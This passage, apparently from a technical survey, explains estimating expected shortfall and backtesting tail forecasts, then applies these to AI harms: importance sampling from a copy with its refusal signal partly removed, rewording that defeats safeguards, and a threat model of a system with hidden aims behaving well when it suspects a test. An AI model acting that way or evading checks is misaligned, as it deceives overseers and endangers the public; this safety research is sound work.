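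Suppose accidents follow the standard example, except that one in ten of those with a loss above 100 becomes self-spreading, which multiplies the loss by 1,000. An accident then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being self-spreading. Without spreading, ES at 0.99 is 20. Accidents above 100 have an average loss of 200 before any spreading, so the self-spreading ones average 200,000. They add 0.00001 × 199,800/0.01, or about 200, to ES, which brings the true value to about 220. A record of 10,000 accidents has a 90% chance of containing no self-spreading case, and every excess in such a record follows the fitted Pareto tail. A better fit or a more careful choice of threshold would bring the estimate closer to 20, not to the true value of about 220.

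The river Aare is a milder real case. From 1999 onwards, it exceeded the 100-year level calculated from the 1930–1958 data several times. Swiss authorities found a break in the 1990s but no clear cause. EQRN still worked without retraining, probably because the change also affected the river flows and rainfall it used as inputs. It would not detect a new mechanism that left those inputs unchanged.

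Defenders of extreme value theory can reply that every other method has the same weakness. Engelke and colleagues point out that any guarantee in regions without data needs additional assumptions, and they regard those of extreme value theory as mild. Using a network whose quantile estimates flatten at high levels also means assuming that much larger losses don't occur, but the user may never notice. With a GPD, the assumption is explicit in the value of ξ, and a critic who thinks it should be 0.7 instead of 0.5 can work out the effect on the estimate with a short calculation.

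This is a good argument for preferring a GPD to an unexamined network, and GPDs are useful in practice. For example, Engelke and colleagues describe a 2025 method that fits a GPD to the misses in conformal prediction, which lets the intervals reach confidence levels that would otherwise require more known answers. But the stated assumption may still be false, and varying ξ doesn't account for a change of mechanism. In the accident example, even a ξ of 0.7 with σ = 5 gives an ES of only 27 at level 0.99. To reach 220, someone has to add the self-spreading accidents as a separate term, with a probability and a size based on knowledge of how such accidents spread.

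## How can an estimate be tested before a catastrophe happens?

Smaller losses, which occur long before a catastrophe, can test part of the estimate. They show whether losses exceed the forecast quantiles as often as they should, and whether the losses that do are as large as the forecast ES implies. A forecast can get the frequency right and the size wrong, or the reverse.

### Counting exceedances

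Suppose a model forecasts the quantile at level α in each of n independent trials, and N of the losses turn out larger. If the forecasts are right and the loss is continuous, each loss exceeds its quantile with probability 1−α, so N should be close to n(1−α). The probability of m or more exceedances is

P(N ≥ m) = Σ C(n, k) × (1−α)^k × α^(n−k), with k running from m to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. If this probability is below 5% at the observed count, the tester rejects the quantiles as too low.

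The overall rate of exceedances can be correct even when the forecasts are wrong in every situation. In the earlier example, half the situations have ξ = 0.5 and half have ξ = 0.25, but the network's estimate at level 0.999 is 22.4 for all of them. Losses exceed 22.4 about 0.2% of the time in the dangerous half and almost never in the other half. The overall rate is 0.1%, which is correct for that level, so the tester has to count exceedances separately for each kind of situation.

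Exceedances can also cluster in time. *CAESar* (Gatta, Lillo and Mazzarisi, 2024) uses a test by Peter Christoffersen to check for this in forecasts of stock market losses. The test compares how often an exceedance follows another exceedance with how often one follows an ordinary day. The two rates should be equal.

### Measuring the size of the exceedances

Carlo Acerbi and Balázs Székely proposed tests that compare each exceedance with the forecast ES, written ê. Gatta and colleagues use two of them, which for losses in the upper tail become

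Z₁ = (1/N) × Σ L/ê and Z₂ = (1/(n(1−α))) × Σ L/ê,

where both sums run over the exceedances only. For a continuous loss and correct forecasts, each statistic is 1 on average. Values well above 1 suggest that the forecast ES is too low.

The network that is correct for the standard example up to level 0.99 but outputs 10 at every higher level passes the first test, because its exceedance count at 0.99 is right. But its ES estimate is 10 and the exceedances average 20, so Z₁ is about 2.

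Z₁ measures only the size of exceedances, while Z₂ combines their size and frequency, so errors in one can offset errors in the other. In the standard example at level 0.99, the true quantile is 10 and the true ES is 20. A forecaster who instead reports 7.1 and 28.3 sees twice as many exceedances as expected, but their average size is half the reported ES, so Z₂ still averages 1, as it would for a correct forecast.

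Gatta and colleagues judge how far above 1 is too far by drawing 10,000 new samples from the recorded exceedances and measuring how much the statistic varies. This works poorly for heavy tails, because resampling can't produce a loss larger than the largest on record. In the standard example, three in four exceedances are smaller than ES, so a short record can easily make a low forecast look adequate. Gatta and colleagues test on one year of daily data at a time, which gives two or three exceedances at level 0.99.

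### Testing as losses arrive

Those tests fix the number of trials in advance. A supervisor who repeats one every month and stops at the first rejection will eventually reject a correct forecast. Wang, Wang and Ziegel (2025), in *E-backtesting*, avoid this with e-values, which measure evidence as the winnings of a gambler who bets against the forecast. For a reported quantile z and a reported ES of r, the payoff per unit staked, in a form that Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026), in *On E-Backtesting*, derive from Rockafellar and Uryasev's minimisation formula, is

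X = (L − z)+ / ((1−α) × (r − z)).

If both reports are right, X is 1 on average and the bet is fair. If r is below the true ES, X is more than 1 on average, whatever z is. The test runs as follows:

1. Start with capital M = 1.
2. Before each trial, choose the share λ of the capital to bet, using only past data.
3. After the trial, multiply M by 1 − λ + λX.
4. Reject the forecast if M ever reaches 1/ε, where ε is the accepted risk of a false alarm.

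If the forecasts are right, the probability that M ever reaches 1/ε is at most ε, by Ville's inequality (1939). The supervisor can therefore check M after every loss and stop the test at any time.

Suppose a bank reports the correct quantile of 10 for the standard example but an ES of 15 instead of 20. With λ = 0.002, each trial without an exceedance multiplies the capital by 0.998, and a loss of 30 multiplies it by about 1.8. The capital typically grows twentyfold, the threshold for a 5% false alarm risk, after about 5,000 trials, including about 50 exceedances. The test is valid even though the loss has infinite variance. A network whose ES estimate equals its quantile estimate, such as the one with the flat tail, fails at the first exceedance because r − z is zero.

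All seven earlier tests that Wang and colleagues compare need assumptions about how the losses are distributed or how they depend on one another. Their own test needs no such assumptions, but it does require a correct quantile. In the standard example, a bank that reports the right ES of 20 and a quantile of 5 gives the gambler an average payoff of 1.33, so the bank will probably fail the test. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (Wang and Yu, 2026) removes the need for a quantile forecast by counting only the evidence that remains under every candidate quantile. It instead assumes that the losses either are independent with the same distribution or follow a particular time-series model. Ruodu Wang, who co-wrote both papers, suggests using e-values to monitor forecasts outside banking too.

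### How many trials a test needs

In 10,000 trials, about 10 outcomes should exceed a correct 0.999 quantile. If the true exceedance rate is 0.15% instead of 0.1%, about 15 will. To keep the risk of a false alarm below 5%, the tester can reject the estimate only when the count is above 15, which happens just 43% of the time if the true rate is 0.15%. Raising the chance of detection to 80% takes about 30,000 trials. At level 0.9999, detecting the same relative error with the same probability takes about 300,000.

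A record with no events also leaves the event's rate uncertain. If an event has probability p per trial, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1−p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So 10,000 trials without an event show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 0.03%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million trials without an event.

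Oestmann and Dickhaus work out how long the e-value test needs. They consider a forecaster who has the right quantile but puts the average excess over it at half its true size, and they ask for an 80% chance of detection. Their threshold is 3.5 instead of 20. It has no formal guarantee, but in their simulations of 1,000 trials it gave false alarms for fewer than 4% of correct forecasts. If all exceedances are equally large, the approximate requirements are:

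| Level | Trials | Expected exceedances |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 339 | 17 |
| 0.99 | 1,811 | 18 |
| 0.999 | 18,124 | 18 |

The test needs about the same number of exceedances at every level, so each extra nine, as in going from 0.99 to 0.999, requires ten times as many trials. It usually needs more trials when the exceedances vary in size. In simulations with a generalized Pareto tail with ξ = 0.2, the test needed 4,754 trials at 0.99. At 0.999, it had more than a 20% chance of missing even a forecaster who put the excess at a tenth of its true size, using 6,000 trials.

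Some errors take only slightly more trials to detect at the 0.999 level than at 0.99. When Oestmann and Dickhaus had the forecaster assume an exponential tail where the true ξ was 0.2, detection took 3,563 trials at 0.99 and 4,064 at 0.999. Exceedances are much rarer at the higher level, but the error is larger. Calculated from the formulas for the two tails, the forecast ES is 28% too low at 0.99 and 43% too low at 0.999.

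A forecast that is right on average but too low in dangerous periods is much harder to detect. Oestmann and Dickhaus simulated returns with changing volatility and a forecaster who reported the same values every day. When the shocks were skewed and heavy-tailed, the test had less than a 70% chance of detecting the problem over 6,000 days at level 0.99, at every threshold they tried. They suggest setting the test's bets from a short window of recent data, which helped in related cases.

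### Upper bounds on expected shortfall

Instead of testing a forecast, we can ask for a number that ES stays below with, say, 95% confidence. One method starts from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. With probability at least 1−δ, the recorded share of losses up to x differs from the true probability F(x) by no more than

ε = √(log(2/δ)/(2n))

at every x simultaneously. The true quantile at level τ is then at most the recorded quantile at level τ+ε. Above level 1−ε the record has nothing to offer, and the largest possible loss B has to stand in. Writing qₙ for the recorded quantiles, this gives

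ES(α) ≤ (1/(1−α)) × { ∫ qₙ(τ+ε) dτ + ε × B }, with τ running from α to 1−ε.

For 10,000 records and 95% confidence, ε is 0.0136. This is more than the 0.01 probability in the worst 1%, so at α = 0.99 the bound is B. Reducing the weight on B to a tenth takes 1.8 million records. A method based on the Berk–Jones statistic is tighter near the ends of the distribution, but it also has to use B beyond the largest recorded losses.

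The estimate depends on B partly because the data can't rule out rare catastrophes. Ten thousand losses without a catastrophe are compatible with a catastrophe rate of 0.03%, which is 3% of the worst 1% of outcomes. If the cap B is 8 billion deaths, catastrophes of that size at that rate would add 240 million deaths to ES at 0.99.

### Limiting toxic answers from a language model

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses an upper bound of this kind to control a system as well as assess it. The loss is a human rating of how toxic an answer is, or zero if the model declines to answer. Human ratings are expensive, so the running system has only a cheap machine rating, which may be badly wrong.

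Like conformal prediction, the procedure relies on cases with known answers, and it doesn't retrain the model:

1. For each of n prompts, generate a set of candidate answers and have people rate them all.
2. For each possible cutoff, keep the candidates whose machine rating is below it, and record the worst human rating among them as the loss for that prompt.
3. Estimate ES from the n sorted losses and add a margin for sampling error.
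4. Choose the highest cutoff at which the estimate plus margin stays within the target, provided that it also does so at every lower cutoff.

In use, the system samples answers until one has a machine rating below the cutoff. For 95% confidence, the margin is 1.645 × s/√n, where s is calculated by raising every loss below the α-quantile to that quantile, taking the standard deviation of the resulting losses, and dividing it by 1−α.

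The guarantee is that ES stays within the target with probability at least 95% over the random choice of prompts for people to rate. It assumes that the prompts are independent, that future prompts come from the same distribution, that the ratings have a fixed range and a continuous distribution, and that ES rises continuously with the cutoff. It holds for any language model, however accurate the machine ratings are. Chen and colleagues introduce the guarantee as one for finite samples, but the theorem for their preferred version holds only in the limit of many prompts. They also give versions based on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz and Berk–Jones bounds, which are valid for finite samples and explicitly use the maximum possible rating.

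They tested all three on 10,000 prompts and answers from Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023. They used an existing toxicity classifier in place of human raters, and copies of it retrained on biased data in place of the machine rater. The rank correlations between the original classifier's scores and the copies' scores were 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78. The tests used 60% of the prompts to set the cutoff and the rest to check it, at ES levels of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 and with targets from 0.15 to 0.35.

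All three versions kept the average ES within the target. The preferred version came closest to the target and needed the fewest sampled answers, and its advantage grew with the level. This follows from the formulas. With 6,000 prompts and a cap of 1, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz bound at level 0.9 includes 0.175 for the cap alone, already above the strictest target. Machine ratings that agreed better with the "human" ones also reduced the computation needed to run the system.

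At level 0.9, about 600 of the 6,000 prompts are in the tail, so the experiment provides no evidence about rare disasters. The fixed range of the ratings also makes the problem much easier. A kind of answer that never appears among 6,000 prompts probably has a rate below 0.05%, and with a maximum rating of 1 it can add at most 0.005 to ES at 0.9. That is reassuring only if the ratings reflect how much harm an answer does, and an insult and an answer that gets thousands of people killed could both have a rating near 1.

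### Why an upper bound needs a cap

If losses have no upper limit, no method can produce a useful upper bound on the mean from data alone. Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved this in 1956.

Suppose a rule takes a record of n trials and returns an upper bound on the mean loss, and the bound is correct at least 95% of the time for every loss with a finite mean. Take an ordinary loss and add a disaster of size S with probability 1/(10n) per trial. About 90% of records contain no disaster and look exactly like records of the ordinary loss. Because the rule can fail on at most 5% of all records, its bound must exceed the new mean on at least 94% of the disaster-free ones. This holds however large S is, and the new mean grows without limit as S grows, so the rule must return infinity at least 94% of the time for the ordinary loss.

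ES is never less than the mean, so the same holds for ES. Knowing that a cap exists doesn't help unless we know a value for it, because every loss in the argument can have a finite maximum. A finite guarantee for ES therefore requires a bounded harm score, an assumed cap, or an assumption about the shape of the tail.

The result rules out only upper bounds on ES. If losses are never negative, data can still show that ES is above some value, so the e-value test can reject a forecast as too low without assuming a cap. But without a cap, passing the test never proves that the forecast is high enough.

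### Tests on losses with a known answer

Researchers can also test an estimation procedure on simulated losses. If they choose the loss distribution, they know the true ES and can run the entire procedure thousands of times on samples as short as the real record. When no formula gives the true ES of the simulated losses, Barrera and colleagues' check with pairs of simulated losses serves a similar purpose.

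*Expected shortfall estimation and capital coverage under overlapping scenarios* (Aichele, Cialenco and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to examine a common practice in banks. Regulators want ES for ten-day losses, but a trading year has only 25 separate ten-day periods. Banks therefore use a window that moves forward one day at a time, which gives about 250 ten-day losses, each sharing nine days with the next. They then apply formulas designed for independent losses.

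Aichele and colleagues drew a million samples of 250 losses from each of several distributions and applied six standard estimators of ES at level 0.975. For separate daily losses without volatility clustering, the typical estimator was nearly unbiased or slightly overestimated ES. With overlapping ten-day losses, the average estimate was too low, by about 5% for normal losses and 19% for a generalized Pareto loss with ξ = 1/3. Part of the difference between the daily and ten-day results arises because ten-day losses have a different distribution. The normal case isolates the effect of the overlap. In that case, 250 overlapping losses were equivalent to only about 57 independent ones.

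The basic estimator averages the largest recorded losses. Its underestimation is unsurprising, because the earlier proof that it is never too high on average doesn't require independent losses. Overlap makes the underestimation worse by reducing the information in the sample. Estimators that put more weight on the largest loss reduced the underestimation but didn't remove it.

A reserve equal to the true ES would cover the mean of the worst 2.5% of outcomes. Across the distributions without volatility clustering, reserves based on separate losses covered, on average, the mean of the worst 2.9%, and those based on overlapping losses covered only the mean of the worst 7%. Real data on 12 market risk factors and 99 share portfolios showed a similar pattern, and in the median case the percentage roughly doubled with overlapping losses. The ratio of ES at 0.975 to the 99% quantile, a common check,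 changed comparatively little, so a supervisor who watched only that ratio could miss the problem.

Rolling ten-year totals of disaster losses would raise the same concern. A simulation study can expose such flaws at any level, including 0.9999, but only for the tails the researcher thought to include.

### From level 0.99 to level 0.9999

Passing both kinds of test at 0.99 is evidence that the quantile there and the typical excess over it are roughly right. It is much weaker evidence about 0.9999, because small errors in the shape of the tail grow with the level. Suppose the truth is the standard example, and a forecaster uses a generalized Pareto tail above the correct 99% quantile, with the correct scale of 5 but ξ = 0.3 instead of 0.5:

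| Level | Forecast ES | True ES | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 17 | 20 | 14% too low |
| 0.9999 | 88 | 200 | 56% too low |

An exceedance count at 0.99 can't detect this error, because the quantile there is correct. The forecast excess at 0.99 is 71% of the true one. Under Oestmann and Dickhaus's approximation, detecting an error of about that size takes at least 6,000 trials. The gap between their approximation and their simulations for ξ = 0.2 suggests that it takes about 16,000, so a test on 10,000 trials could easily miss the error.

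Testing at the 0.9999 level doesn't help much with the same record. The forecast quantile at that level is 60 instead of the true 100, so 10,000 trials produce about 2.8 exceedances on average where the forecaster expects one. With a 5% false alarm risk, a test based on this count detects the error only 31% of the time.

These figures assume that a single smooth tail runs through both levels. If accidents can also become self-spreading, as in the earlier example, and 1 in 100,000 does, a record of 10,000 accidents will probably contain no such case. A test at any level would then pass a forecast that leaves such cases out. A record would need about 300,000 accidents to have a 95% chance of containing at least one.

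## How is tail risk estimated for harms from AI systems?

There is no long record of catastrophes caused by AI systems, so researchers can't estimate tail risk by ranking past losses or fitting a distribution to the largest ones. They can instead sample a model's answers thousands of times and score each one for harm, which produces plenty of data but doesn't measure deaths or financial losses. They can also model how an AI failure could lead to deaths or financial losses, which gives estimates in the right units but relies on very little data.

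### Sampling a model's answers

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a request that it refuses thousands of times can still get a harmful answer once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. They generated 10,000 answers per request, and a judge model rated each answer from 0 to 1, with 0.75 or more counting as harmful. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful one, but 74% got at least one over 10,000 answers. Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6% on single answers but reached only 64% over 10,000, so a test with one answer per request would have missed the difference.

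The study estimates a probability for each request, namely the chance p that an answer is harmful. Counting harmful answers is slow when p is small, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling:

1. Make an unsafe copy of the model by partly removing the internal signal that leads it to refuse.
2. Sample answers from the copy, which gives harmful ones much more often.
3. Weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.
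4. Add up the weights and divide by the number of samples.

Suppose the probability of a harmful answer is 0.01% under the original model and 5% under the copy, and each harmful answer is 500 times as likely under the copy. A thousand samples from the copy contain about 50 harmful answers. Each has a weight of 1/500, so the estimated probability of a harmful answer under the original model is (50 × 1/500)/1,000, or 0.01%. A thousand samples from the original model would contain no harmful answers about 90% of the time.

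In the experiments, importance sampling matched direct counting with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. The direct counts used 10,000 answers, so they can't confirm estimates far below 1 in 10,000, such as the published estimate of 5 in a trillion. The estimate will also usually be too low if the steered copy hardly ever gives some kind of harmful answer that the original model occasionally gives, because most runs won't include that kind of answer. Steering the copy requires access to the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for closed models.

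Small changes in wording had large effects on the estimates. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the most harmful rewording. An estimate for a single wording is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in use.

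### Forecasting the worst request

A developer who has tested a few thousand requests may want to know how bad the worst one will be after release. If F(t) is the share of requests whose p is at most t, the probability that n independent requests include one with p above t is

1 − F(t)^n.

For example, if one request in 10,000 has a p above 10%, the chance that a set of 5,000 requests includes at least one of them is 39%. Angell and colleagues tested this formula by estimating F from 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests and forecasting the worst case among the rest. The forecasts were close at several thresholds. But the random split left rewordings of almost every original request in both groups, so the test doesn't show that the forecast works for new kinds of request.

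Setting the forecast probability to one half gives the median worst case among n requests, which is the quantile of p at level 2^(−1/n), or about 1 − 0.69/n. For 5,000 requests, that level is 0.99986. An evaluation set of 2,300 requests is expected to contain only about 0.3 requests above that quantile, so a forecast for a much larger deployment has to extrapolate.

Jones, Tong and colleagues made such forecasts with extreme value theory in *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* (2025). According to Angell and colleagues, they avoided repeated sampling by using the probability of one fixed, handwritten harmful output in place of p. This takes little compute but underestimates p whenever the model can express the same harm in other words. The 2025 paper's forecast of the worst request is in effect an extrapolated quantile.

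Neither study estimates ES. With a loss of 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, ES would add nothing, because it is p/(1−α) until it reaches 1. If the judge instead gave each answer a graded loss L, the importance weights w could supply ES through Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula:

ES(α) = the minimum over c of c + (average of w × (L − c)+)/(1−α),

where the average runs over samples from the unsafe copy. This would be a small change to the calculation, but the judge would need a scale on which the worst answers really stand out.

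### Estimating without finding a bad input

All of these methods need requests that at least sometimes produce harm. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for methods that work without them, because the inputs that trigger a catastrophe may be too rare for testers to find, and users may search harder than the testers did. A system with hidden aims might also behave well whenever it suspects a test. It would probably still misjudge occasionally whether it was being tested, which would give it a small but detectable probability of catastrophic behaviour. A rough estimate of that probability could be enough, since such a system would act catastrophically far more often than a harmless one does by accident.

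The proposed method tracks a distribution of inputs through the network. The simplest version approximates the activity in each layer with a multivariate normal distribution. It calculates the mean and covariance that the next layer would produce from the current approximation, then uses the normal distribution with those values as the next approximation. Because each approximation depends on the previous one, errors can build up from layer to layer. A second network that detects catastrophes then converts the last layer's approximation into a probability of catastrophe.

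The Alignment Research Center gives an example in which a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, each with probability 1/100. The probability of catastrophe is 10^−40 if the features are independent and 1/100 if they always occur together, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how the features are related in situations that nobody has observed. A normal approximation also has a light tail, even if the true tail is heavy.

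So far the approach is mostly a proposal. The Alignment Research Center reports that its methods had not outperformed importance sampling and that it doesn't know how to build the catastrophe detector. In *Estimating the probabilities of rare outputs in language models* (2024), two of its collaborators, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, took up the narrower problem of estimating the probability that a randomly drawn request makes a model produce one particular output. This work also estimates only a probability, not how much harm the output does.

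### Training that penalises the tail

Developers usually adjust a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a separate reward model on people's preferences to score answers, and train the language model to earn a high average score. In that average, many good answers can outweigh a few terrible ones.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average with ES. If the loss is the negative reward plus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, the objective is to minimise the ES of the loss, averaged over many prompts and levels. The language model receives the level as an input, so a user can choose how cautious it should be without retraining it.

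The method uses a learned quantile model, a small network that takes the prompt and a quantile level and outputs a threshold. Training adjusts the threshold using Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, which is optimized when the threshold equals the quantile of the loss at that level. The language model then learns mainly from answers whose loss exceeds the threshold.

The table gives results for Pythia-70M, a very small model, on two tasks: continuing a text without toxicity, where lower scores are better, and writing a positive film review, where higher scores are better. Each figure is an average over the worst 20% of outcomes (level 0.8) or the worst 80% (level 0.2).

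| Model | Toxicity, worst 20% | Toxicity, worst 80% | Review, worst 20% | Review, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.460 | 0.400 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Older method, trained on worst 90% | 0.292 | 0.094 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Older method, trained on worst 10% | 0.105 | 0.086 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Adjustable, set to the level shown | 0.105 | 0.083 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

Training on nearly the whole distribution improved the broad average of the reviews but made the worst 20% worse than before. Training on the worst 10% was instead weak on the broad average, and the adjustable model did well at both levels. The review scores varied a lot between training runs, with standard deviations of about 0.2, so the toxicity results are more reliable. Liu and colleagues measure everything with learned scoring models, and their highest training level, 0.9, is far from the one-in-a-thousand answer.

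In *Beyond Expectations*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2025) let a user specify an improvement at any quantile of the reward, and they enforce it by adding terms to the reward. In tests on conversation and code, they report significantly better answers in the targeted tail with no loss of overall performance. But a quantile target does not limit how bad the answers beyond that quantile can be.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare whole distributions. They use a cost model that scores harmfulness, and they want every quantile of the cost to be lower than in a reference model. The constraint they train with is

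∫ w(τ) × (q_ref(τ) − q_new(τ))+ dτ ≥ κ, with τ running from 0 to 1,

where the weights w say which levels matter and κ is the required improvement. If w is 1/(1−α) above α and zero below it, and no quantile in that range gets worse, the constraint guarantees that ES falls by at least κ.

The condition about quantiles getting worse matters because the formula counts only improvements. Suppose α is 0.9 and κ is 10. A new model lowers the cost by 12 at every level from 0.9 to 0.99 but raises it by 200 above that. The integral is 10.8, which meets the constraint, yet ES rises by 9.2. Chittepu and colleagues say that such reversals typically shrink towards zero as training converges.

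Using a 3-billion-parameter model, they compared their versions with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that limits only the average cost. The cost model classified 97% of answers as safe with the ES weights, 93% with Safe RLHF, and 55% before either kind of safety training. The ES weights gave a lower ES than Safe RLHF, but a higher average cost and less helpful answers. Weights that rise exponentially with the level gave 96% safe answers and helpfulness similar to Safe RLHF's.

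The cost model that scored these answers had also guided the training. On a separate set of harmful prompts with an independent judge, the version with ES weights won 29% of comparisons against Safe RLHF, lost 25% and tied the rest. That difference is negligible given the variation between runs.

Any method that learns from a model's own bad answers has fewer of them to learn from as the model improves. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) train a second model to find low-reward answers, then lower the probability that the first model gives them. In a toy experiment with answers of at most two tokens (words or parts of words), they could calculate the probability of a bad output exactly. Ordinary training lowered it quickly and then stalled, while their method kept lowering it with almost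 no effect on the average reward. The method targets the probability of bad outputs, so it doesn't estimate expected shortfall either.

Developers can also control a model's outputs without changing the model. They can use the cutoff from Chen and colleagues, or a guardrail that blocks an action if a Bayesian predictor's estimate of the probability of harm is too high.

### From a harm score to a loss to society

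A harm score rates a single answer and does not measure the loss to society that may result. In Angell and colleagues' tests, for example, a general outline of how people forge passports scored 0.75. The loss depends on whether someone uses the outline, whether the forgery works, what the person does with the forged passport, and whether they could have found the same information elsewhere.

The total harm from many answers is also hard to estimate because failures can occur together. Suppose a model gives a million answers a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing one unit of harm. The table compares independent failures with failures that all come from one shared weakness. In the second case, users discover a wording that defeats the safeguards on one day in 1,000, and it causes 1,000 units of harm.

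| | Chance of harm per answer | Mean harm per day | ES of daily harm at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 1 in a million | 1 | 4.4 |
| One shared weakness | 1 in a million | 1 | 100 |

The expected shortfall of a single answer's harm is 0.0001 in both cases, so no test of single answers could distinguish the two cases. A shared weakness is plausible because every copy of a model has the same weights, and users pass on prompts that work.

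### Scenario models

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe how to model risk by laying out each causal step from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely and how severe each step is. They treat a model's score on a capability test as an input to this calculation, whereas most published work stops at the score. They also find that existing estimates tend to neglect dependence between steps.

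In *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) calculates expected shortfall (ES) for an imaginary business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. Because data on AI failures are scarce, he starts with a "lookalike" distribution from a similar older process and adds a small probability of extreme failure.

One version links the stages with a Gaussian copula, which draws a level between 0 and 1 for each stage so that high levels tend to occur together. The simulation converts each level into an outcome with that stage's quantile function, adds the outcomes and repeats. ES is the average of the worst 5% of totals. A second version uses a Markov chain, in which each stage moves between normal operation and minor or major failure.

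| | Copula: 95% quantile | Copula: ES | Markov chain: 95% quantile | Markov chain: ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42.8 | 50.5 | 91.4 | 129.8 |
| AI in one stage | 37.8 | 44.8 | 127.6 | 165.6 |
| AI in all stages | 30.6 | 63.1 | 166.6 | 210.8 |

In the copula version, using AI everywhere lowers the quantile by 29% but raises expected shortfall by 25%, so a manager who looked only at the quantile would see an improvement. In the Markov version, both measures get worse. Perrier chose the parameters himself, so these results are demonstrations rather than findings about AI. The copula totals also seem to add a percentage forecasting error to two durations, which leaves them without a clear unit.

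The picking stage shows which inputs drive ES. Manual picking follows a distribution with a mean of 10, a 95% quantile of 18.3 and an ES of 21.3. The AI system usually follows one with a mean of 8 but fails 2% of the time. Suppose each failure causes a Pareto delay of at least 30. The worst 5% of outcomes then consists of the 2% that are failures and the slowest 3% that aren't, which average 15.8:

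ES(0.95) = (0.02 × mean failure delay + 0.03 × 15.8)/0.05.

The mean failure delay is 30/(1−ξ), which gives:

| Picking system | 95% quantile | ES at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 18.3 | 21 |
| AI, ξ = 0.3 | 14.1 | 27 |
| AI, ξ = 0.5 | 14.1 | 33 |
| AI, ξ = 0.8 | 14.1 | 69 |

With ξ = 0.5, halving the failure probability lowers ES from 33 to 24. So the estimate depends mainly on how often the system fails and how heavy the tail of failures is, the two inputs with the least data. The usual picking time, which a company could measure within days, matters much less.

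The dependence between the stages is also an assumption. In a Gaussian copula, extreme outcomes become nearly independent as the quantile level approaches 1, unless the correlation is perfect. It would therefore understate the probability of a catastrophe in which several stages fail for the same reason. Perrier lists other copulas in which extreme outcomes remain dependent.

### Expected harm and expert judgement

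*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates the mean harm in dollars rather than its tail. For each type of cyberattack, it multiplies the number of attempts per year by the probability of success and the harm per success. It does this with and without AI, and the difference is the extra harm from AI.

An attack has to get through every phase, so its probability of success is the product of the probabilities of passing each one. With five phases, raising the probability of passing each from 60% to 80% raises the chance of overall success from 8% to 33%. A simulated 32-step attack on a company network provides evidence of what models can do. GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, while none of the earlier models in the comparison completed it.

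Anterola and colleagues start their central calculation from worldwide cybercrime losses of about $500 billion a year. They find that access to a model like Mythos Preview would have to fall to 1.5% of the public level to bring the expected added harm down to $1 billion a year, which implies that public access would add roughly $67 billion. They stress that they chose the attack volumes, success rates and effects of restricted access themselves as illustrations. The starting figure alone could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to give a number.

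Their central calculations hold the harm per successful attack fixed. If attacks are numerous and independent, the yearly total then hardly varies, and ES is only slightly above the mean. A heavy tail could come from exactly what this leaves out, such as one attack that does a thousand times the usual damage or a flaw that exposes many targets at once. If the yearly harm followed a Pareto distribution instead, its ES would be

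ES(α) = mean × (1−α)^(−ξ).

Expert surveys are another starting point. In late 2025, 272 AI experts rated 24 risks in a three-round Delphi survey, which lets experts revise their answers after seeing the group's. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, within five years. With practical countermeasures, the number of such risks fell to five.

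A probability of exceeding a threshold is one point on the loss distribution. Because this threshold can refer to deaths or to money, however, the answers don't give a quantile of either. Suppose the experts had meant money alone and the chance was exactly 10%. The 90% quantile would be $100 billion, and a Pareto tail would give an ES at 0.99 of $100 billion × 10^ξ/(1−ξ). The table compares the two starting points:

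| ξ | ES at 0.99 from a mean of $67 billion a year | ES at 0.99 from a 10% chance of $100 billion in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $168 billion | $198 billion |
| 0.5 | $670 billion | $632 billion |
| 0.8 | $2.7 trillion | $3.2 trillion |

The columns cover different risks and periods, so their similarity is a coincidence. In both, raising ξ from 0.2 to 0.8 multiplies ES by about 16. Neither the expected-harm model nor the survey estimates ξ.

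### From learned quantiles to catastrophic harm

Using a learned quantile model to estimate the expected shortfall of catastrophic harm would require all of the following steps. Of the works named here, only the first three have results from real AI systems.

| Step | Progress |
|---|---|
| Estimate the probability of a harmful answer | Angell and colleagues did this for five open models |
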